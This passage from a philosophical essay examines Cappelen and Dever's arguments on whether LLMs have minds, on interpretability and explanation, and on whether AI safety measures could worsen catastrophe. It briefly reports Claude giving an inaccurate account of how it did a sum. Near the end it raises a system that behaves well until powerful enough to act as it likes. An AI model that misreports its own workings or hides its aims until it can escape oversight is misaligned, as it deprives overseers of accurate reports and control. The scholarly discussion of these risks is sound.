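3. Answering is an action. Anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals, and anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.
4. So ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it can reason.

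The links in the second and third steps are meant as good evidence, not definitions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, people reasonably suspect him, though he could be innocent. Cappelen and Dever use this distinction to set aside Searle's Chinese Room and a later story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages without understanding them. They say such stories show at most that behaviour *could* mislead us, which everyone already knew.

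Cappelen and Dever also reject the common "just an X" fallacy. Critics say that an LLM is just autocomplete, as if that ruled out its being anything more. But a van Gogh painting is plant pigment suspended in oil, and it is also a work of art. A more careful critic might say that text prediction fully explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding, the critic has granted that LLMs understand, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed that they don't. This reply is too quick, because the critic could mean that prediction explains which words appear on the screen, and that nobody needs to add understanding to explain them. Their better reply is that nobody knows how to give such an explanation in practice, for LLMs or for brains.

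### Are people good at spotting minds?

The argument depends almost entirely on its first step. The evidence about loose talk makes it hard to dismiss "it answered my question" as a figure of speech, but Fintan Mallory has suggested that users are playing make-believe. Children at a pretend tea party treat leaves as cups, and if a leaf blows away, then in the game someone has lost a cup. On Mallory's view, users similarly pretend that a chatbot has said something when it produces a sentence.

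Cappelen and Dever reply to Mallory that people normally drop a pretence when asked about it, get tired of it, and change its rules as they go. Children whose stick breaks during a sword fight can decide that the sword is still whole, but nobody decides that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count today as a question about Hitchcock films. This seems a good reply, but users could still be sincere and wrong.

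Cappelen and Dever argue that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and would put the success rate well over 99%. Hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, didn't fool people for long. One company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it found the conversation ridiculous after four of its sentences. They add that people can do this without a theory of understanding. Biologists identified frogs long before they knew what makes something a frog, and we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her.

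But people built up this record in a world where almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Fluent conversation was an excellent sign of a mind, and companies have now trained machines on human text to produce it. People's success in judging refrigerators is therefore little evidence of how well they will judge these machines. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry that people recognise other people rather than minds, and reply that readers of fiction happily attribute thoughts to creatures with very strange bodies. That suggests people don't rely on a human body as the cue, but they could still be relying on conversation. Cappelen and Dever also say it would be silly to doubt that friendly aliens who landed and began chatting to us understood English. I agree, but unlike chatbots, the aliens wouldn't have learned to talk by imitating billions of pages of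 our writing.

A sceptic can therefore reject the first step as a mistake, without calling it a metaphor. Cappelen and Dever cite a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which found that researchers increasingly describe language models in human terms. This does little to answer the sceptic, because the study would have found the same thing if the researchers were all making the same mistake. The objection weakens the evidence that LLMs have minds, but doesn't show that they have none.

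Another sceptic, Adam, might accept the first step but reject the links. He agrees that the chatbot Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it *knows* the answer. Cappelen and Dever object that exams would be pointless if answers weren't evidence of knowledge, and that Adam has no reason to treat Claude differently from a student. They also say that his view makes the correct answers look like flukes. This is less persuasive, because Adam can explain them by the many texts that name Madrid as the capital.

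Adam could also point to satnavs. A satnav reliably answers questions about routes, and drivers say that it told them to turn left, but few of them conclude that it has beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever's remarks about ELIZA suggest a response. ELIZA was narrow and inflexible, whereas LLMs can talk about almost anything and adjust to fine details. This difference is real, but relying on it means that the case for LLMs rests largely on their flexibility, and that the fact that they answer questions supports the conclusion less than the argument suggests.

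### Walking across the Channel

LLMs also make strange mistakes. Cappelen and Dever adapted a question from Douglas Hofstadter and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that Dave Yeates had walked across at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. They next asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it said no. Hofstadter took answers like this to show that there are no concepts behind the text.

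Cappelen and Dever reply that a wrong answer is still an answer, and that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, yet no one doubts they have minds. A critic could say that LLMs fail far more often than children do. In one test with toy blocks, GPT-3 produced workable plans 1% of the time, against 78% for people. In another, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Cappelen and Dever warned that scores like these might soon improve, and they did, so this is now the weakest form of the objection.

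Some of the mistakes are more worrying because they are absurd or come on very easy tasks. Cappelen and Dever think that many of these can be explained without denying that the system has a mind. The question about the Channel assumes that somebody has walked across it, and a system with a strong compulsion to do as it is asked might invent a walker. In a version of the puzzle about a farmer ferrying a fox, a chicken and some grain, the boat is big enough for everything, yet ChatGPT still made the usual series of trips. When told to read the puzzle carefully, it gave the sensible answer, as a student who had rushed might. These explanations assume that the system has something like motives and attention, so they show that the mistakes are compatible with a mind but are not evidence that it has one.

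The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati offers a rival explanation, that LLMs don't plan but approximately recall plans from their training text. He compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. Cappelen and Dever respond by imagining Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching how his audience reacts to each chalk mark. If he can prove new lemmas and use them in further proofs, they say, he is a mathematician with an odd method. Likewise, approximate recall could be a way of planning. This is plausible when the method works on new problems, though we would also need to know how much of the mathematics the audience supplies.

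### What are LLMs supposed to lack?

Other critics argue that LLMs lack something that minds need, such as a body, senses or contact with the world. One of Cappelen and Dever's standard replies is that the missing thing isn't necessary, usually because some people lack it too. For example, Murray Shanahan says that LLMs don't share our "form of life", and they reply that people who live very differently from everyone around them can still think and speak.

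At other times they say that the thing is present in an unfamiliar form. They answer the objection that an LLM has no contact with the world by pointing out that people see things and write about them, and that the LLM learns from that writing. They suggest that this long causal route may give it a kind of perception that humans don't have. The route is real, and externalists use it to explain reference. Calling it perception is a bigger step, since someone who reads about a battle in an old newspaper has the same kind of connection to the battle but didn't perceive it.

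Cappelen and Dever also answer some objections by reversing the inference. Suppose detectives think Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If Smith has signed a confession and nobody has searched the house, the detectives should conclude that Smith probably does have a gun. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that LLMs have no suitable intentions, so their outputs are meaningless. Cappelen and Dever can argue that LLMs plainly answer questions, so they have intentions. Both sides can accept that meaning requires intention and disagree about who has the better evidence. If conversation is weaker evidence than Cappelen and Dever think, their argument is weaker too, just as the detectives' would be without the confession.

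Their decision to leave out consciousness is also a problem here. It seems reasonable for belief but is harder to defend for desire, because on some theories wanting something involves being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it. Anyone who holds such a theory will want to know whether an LLM can feel anything before agreeing that it has desires.

### A more modest case

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace these disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. They survey meaning, representation, attitudes, reasoning, agency and consciousness as separate topics, and one can give different answers on different topics.

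Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at internal states as well as behaviour. They consider several theories of what makes a state represent something and argue, partly from research on LLMs' internals, that LLMs meet the main conditions of each. But they think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Cappelen and Dever, by contrast, count answering a question as an action and infer intentions and goals from it. Goldstein and Levinstein's standard seems better for goals, because a single helpful answer doesn't show whether a system would keep pursuing the same end if the wording or the circumstances changed.

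*Deflating Deflationism (2025)* describes Cappelen and Dever as unusual in defending LLM minds across the board. It finds neither of two arguments against such minds decisive. One is that LLMs' apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in new cases, and the other is that the causes of this behaviour have nothing to do with thinking. It then defends the modest view that ordinary talk gives some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to LLMs, provided that having these states doesn't demand too much, while consciousness calls for more caution. Someone who holds this view could agree that Claude believes Madrid is the capital of Spain, but still want to see how Claude behaves over a long task before saying what it wants.

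## What follows for interpretability, explanation and safety?

Lucie still doesn't know why SmartCredit gave her such a low score. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people in her position some right to an explanation. Research on *explainable AI* tries to build systems whose decisions come with explanations people can understand. *Interpretability research*, which overlaps with it, studies a network's internal states to find out what they represent and do. At the end of the 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever suggest that the inside of the network may be the wrong place to look for explanations.

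Cappelen and Dever argue that Lucie can ask for a justification of the claim that she is high risk only if SmartCredit has actually made that claim. A justification also consists of reasons, such as that she missed several payments, and reasons have content too. They then point out that people have always given each other reasons without knowing how their brains are wired. A man who won't lend his cousin money can explain that the cousin never repaid the last loan. So explanation doesn't require knowledge of internal structure. Cappelen and Dever find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant to explanation, in which case studying the network will never produce reasons.

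The first step is open to dispute because, as they admit in a footnote, some philosophers think that reasons are simply facts. If so, the fact that Lucie missed her payments counts against lending to her whether or not any machine represents it. Also, it was the bank that refused the loan, so the bank owes her a justification even if "550" means no more than a falling barometer does. SmartCredit needs to have content only if Lucie wants to know SmartCredit's own reasons.

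The step from "unnecessary" to "irrelevant" is worse. Doctors could recognise many broken legs before X-rays were invented, but X-rays are still relevant to broken legs. Externalism supports the claim that internal states alone don't fix content, but it doesn't follow that studying those states will never reveal reasons. A footprint is Smith's because Smith made it, which nobody can tell from the mud alone, but detectives still have to look at the mud. Early in the book, Cappelen and Dever themselves are open to the idea that SmartCredit has hidden states with content, which would be its reasons for the score. If it does, someone may have to look inside to find out which of them led to the score.

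### What researchers have found inside

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The researchers found patterns of internal activity, called *features*, that appeared for text about Texas and seemed to supply the intermediate step. When they suppressed these features and switched on ones for California, with the prompt unchanged, the model answered "Sacramento".

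This looks a lot like finding a reason. The model produced "Austin" at least partly because Dallas is in Texas, and not only because the names of the two cities often occur together. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but that is still far more than the strong claim allows.

An externalist can reply that the researchers had to look outside the network to call these "Texas" features. They checked which texts activated the features, and those texts are about Texas because of how people use the word. If people had always used "Texas" for some other place, an identical network could have had the same features, and they would have been about that other place. This is a good reply, but it defends only the modest claim. No one can learn from how people use "Texas" which pattern in the network led to "Austin".

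Cappelen and Dever could also say that a cause isn't a justification, since they distinguish the reasons that count in favour of an action from the reasons that lead to it. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason to tax sugary drinks, even if legislators voted for the tax because they owned shares in bottled-water companies. The bank could tell Lucie that her low income justifies its refusal, when SmartCredit's output depended on the fans of French film she follows. Lucie would want to know both. The bank might be able to find the cause without opening the network, by deleting the film fans from her file and running the program again. So Cappelen and Dever are right that internal knowledge isn't always needed, but that isn't a reason to ignore it.

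### Do people explain themselves any better?

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude gave a wrong account of how it did a sum. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, which didn't match its own method. A reader commenting on the forum post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes this kind of learning as training in acting rather than in introspection.

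People also misreport the causes of their own behaviour, which is a problem for Cappelen and Dever's argument. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They gave various reasons for their choice, but nobody mentioned the pair's position. The forum post *Introspection in LLMs* makes the same general point, that people can be wrong about the causes of their behaviour and sometimes make them up. Cappelen and Dever call it indisputable that people can explain their actions without knowing about their brains. But many of those explanations may be false, and if so, another way of checking them would help.

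"Introspective Machines", which Cappelen lists as a paper with Dever for the journal *Philosophical Perspectives*, asks in its subtitle whether LLMs are better at self-reflection than humans. The answer depends a lot on what introspection is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Claude's account of how it does addition fails this standard, but a model that correctly works out its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, can pass. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) argues that a similarly undemanding account leaves out what is essential to introspection. On that account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour.

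One test for introspection is whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider couldn't easily learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained to predict the first, does so. They also changed a model's behaviour and found that the model predicted the new behaviour. This is some evidence of introspection, though people can predict their own choices without knowing what causes them.

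In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested reports about internal states more directly. He added the pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is far from reliable, but nobody can run the same test on people, so the result doesn't settle whether models or people report their internal states better. Lindsey could check the model's answers only because he knew which concept he had added, which shows why research on models' internals matters here.

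### What does a stop-sign detector detect?

An alternative to talking about reasons is the view that outputs are only evidence. Cappelen and Dever discuss this view using a system that blinks a light when it is shown a photograph of a stop sign. Its makers trained it on two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. The light is good evidence of a stop sign only if the system detects stop signs reliably.

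Cappelen and Dever ask what entitles anyone to call the network a reliable detector of *stop signs*. The network responds to a very complicated property of the pixels, which they call S. Most of the photographs in the first pile had S and most of those in the second didn't, but that doesn't guarantee the same pattern in new photographs. Two networks trained on the same photographs can disagree about new ones, which shows that they respond to different properties. A few bits of coloured tape on a stop sign can make a network misclassify it.

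This argument leaves out that engineers routinely hold back some photographs and test the finished system on them. If the system does well on thousands of pictures that were not used to build it, that is good evidence that S goes with stop signs in ordinary conditions. It isn't good evidence about pictures altered to cause errors. But people trust a wall thermometer even though anyone could make it give a false reading with a lit match.

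Cappelen and Dever suspect that the two views will eventually merge, because a full account of what makes the detector reliable would come close to a theory of content. I think this is doubtful, because scientists understand well why tree rings are reliable evidence of a tree's age, yet nobody thinks the tree is making a claim about how old it is.

### A bank that can't say what it is looking for

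The makers of the stop-sign detector knew what they wanted it to find, but in another of Cappelen and Dever's examples the target becomes unclear. A programmer trains a system on a bank's old loans to predict which applicants will default. It sometimes approves people who then default, which costs the bank the loan, and sometimes rejects people who would have repaid, which costs it the interest. The first mistake is more expensive, especially on large loans, so the programmer retrains the system to minimise the money its mistakes lose. It may now make more mistakes about who will default, but the bank earns more. One could say that it has become a worse detector of defaults, or a good detector of *costly* defaults.

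The programmer isn't a financial expert and worries about having chosen the wrong target. So the programmer lets the system experiment with accepting and rejecting applications, and tells it only how well the bank is doing overall. Profits rise sharply. When the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application, the programmer doesn't know.

Cappelen and Dever distinguish what a bank's AI system looks for in loan applications from why it looks for it. They think the goal of finding loans that will be good for the bank explains only why. If a human adviser hired to find such loans said his method was to pick the ones that were good for the bank, the bank would think he was hiding something. He must be going by some other property of the applications, and in the system's case there may be no word for that property. If the system can also change how it scores its own success,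 even its overall goal may become hard to state.

But Cappelen and Dever's own rule, that the right theory of content is the one that gives the interpreters the most knowledge, seems to favour the obvious answer. The bank learns much more from "this loan will be good for us" than from "this loan has P" if nobody knows what P is. Perhaps the output means that the loan will be good for the bank, and P is the system's reason for saying so. A rejected applicant would still want to know what about her made her a bad prospect. Studying the network could also be especially useful here, because the programmer never chose P and can't look it up in the training instructions.

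### Telling a machine not to do harm

A property that nobody can name would be more dangerous in a system with greater power over people. In their chapter on alien content, Cappelen and Dever consider Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics (1942), which forbids robots to injure humans or, through inaction, let them come to harm. A system can follow this rule as written only if it has the concepts of injury and harm. If it has only alien contents, which no human language expresses, people can't give it the rule. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we have to settle whether AI systems have alien contents before we can think about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI's goals to fit human ones.

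That is too strong, since people train dogs not to bite without deciding whether dogs have a concept of harm. But a dog that never bites may still knock over a toddler, and a system's concept could likewise agree with "harm" in every case its makers tested and differ from it in a case they hadn't thought of. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what fixes the concept's content and what role the concept plays. If facts about human flourishing fix the content, the concept may be close enough to harm for the rule to work. They don't say how close it must be, and a small difference could matter. For instance, a system might avoid everything that injures people's bodies but still humiliate them.

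Chatbots learn from a huge amount of text in which people discuss harm, so they are more likely to share our concept of harm than a system trained only on market data. But sharing the concept isn't enough to make them safe, because a system could understand what harm is and still cause it.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) that attempts to make AI safer may make the eventual disaster worse. This is Dever's best-known argument about AI catastrophe. It doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, and would work just as well if AI outputs meant nothing, as long as AI systems could do damage.

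They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling in the end. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would otherwise break a few bones and may now die. The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting anything directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
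2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

So we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

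A lot depends on the first premise. Suppose that failure is certain without safety work and would kill a million people, while with safety work it would kill two million but has only a 40% chance of ever happening. Safety work then reduces the expected number of deaths from 1,000,000 to 800,000, so it is worth doing. Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject this premise *optimists*, and give three reasons to doubt them. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety requires very fine control, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if AI's powers to protect and to harm grow together, the power to harm will sometimes be greater, and later lapses will be worse. These reasons suggest that a failure will happen at some point, but they don't show that it is certain.

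Others would accept that a failure will come and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures such as developing an antiviral drug. They worry that more ambitious ones will delay failures, or spread them out so that some come much earlier and others much later. For example, suppose damage grows with the square of a system's power. A failure at power 10 would do 100 units of damage, but an even chance of failure at 5 or 15 would mean 125 on average, because the later failure would do 225. They admit that some measures avoid this problem. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, so a higher climb could be safer overall.

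The most serious objection is that the argument looks only at the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first successful attack will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They reply that AI may be different, because we can't be sure that the greatest disaster will come whatever we do, and losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures could also attract investment and bring the final disaster forward.

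This reply shows how much the argument depends on small failures preventing larger ones. Unlike the climber's fall, which ends her climb, an AI accident that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If it didn't, and if nobody learned from it, preventing it would simply have saved 10,000 lives. Yet Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn from failures fast enough.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the main safety measure people are calling for is a pause in AI development. A pause is more like getting the climber down than giving her chalk, so the argument doesn't count against it. Cappelen and colleagues could agree, since they mention bans on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

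Published criticism has so far focused on a related argument that Dever did not co-write. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, suggests that people could use AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems, so preventing accidents might make a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this appealing at first sight but doubt that it is right to let people come to serious harm for an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that allowing accidents would lead to a ban. Companies could present a small accident as a fault they can fix, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to do as it liked, so there would be no earlier accident to serve as a warning.
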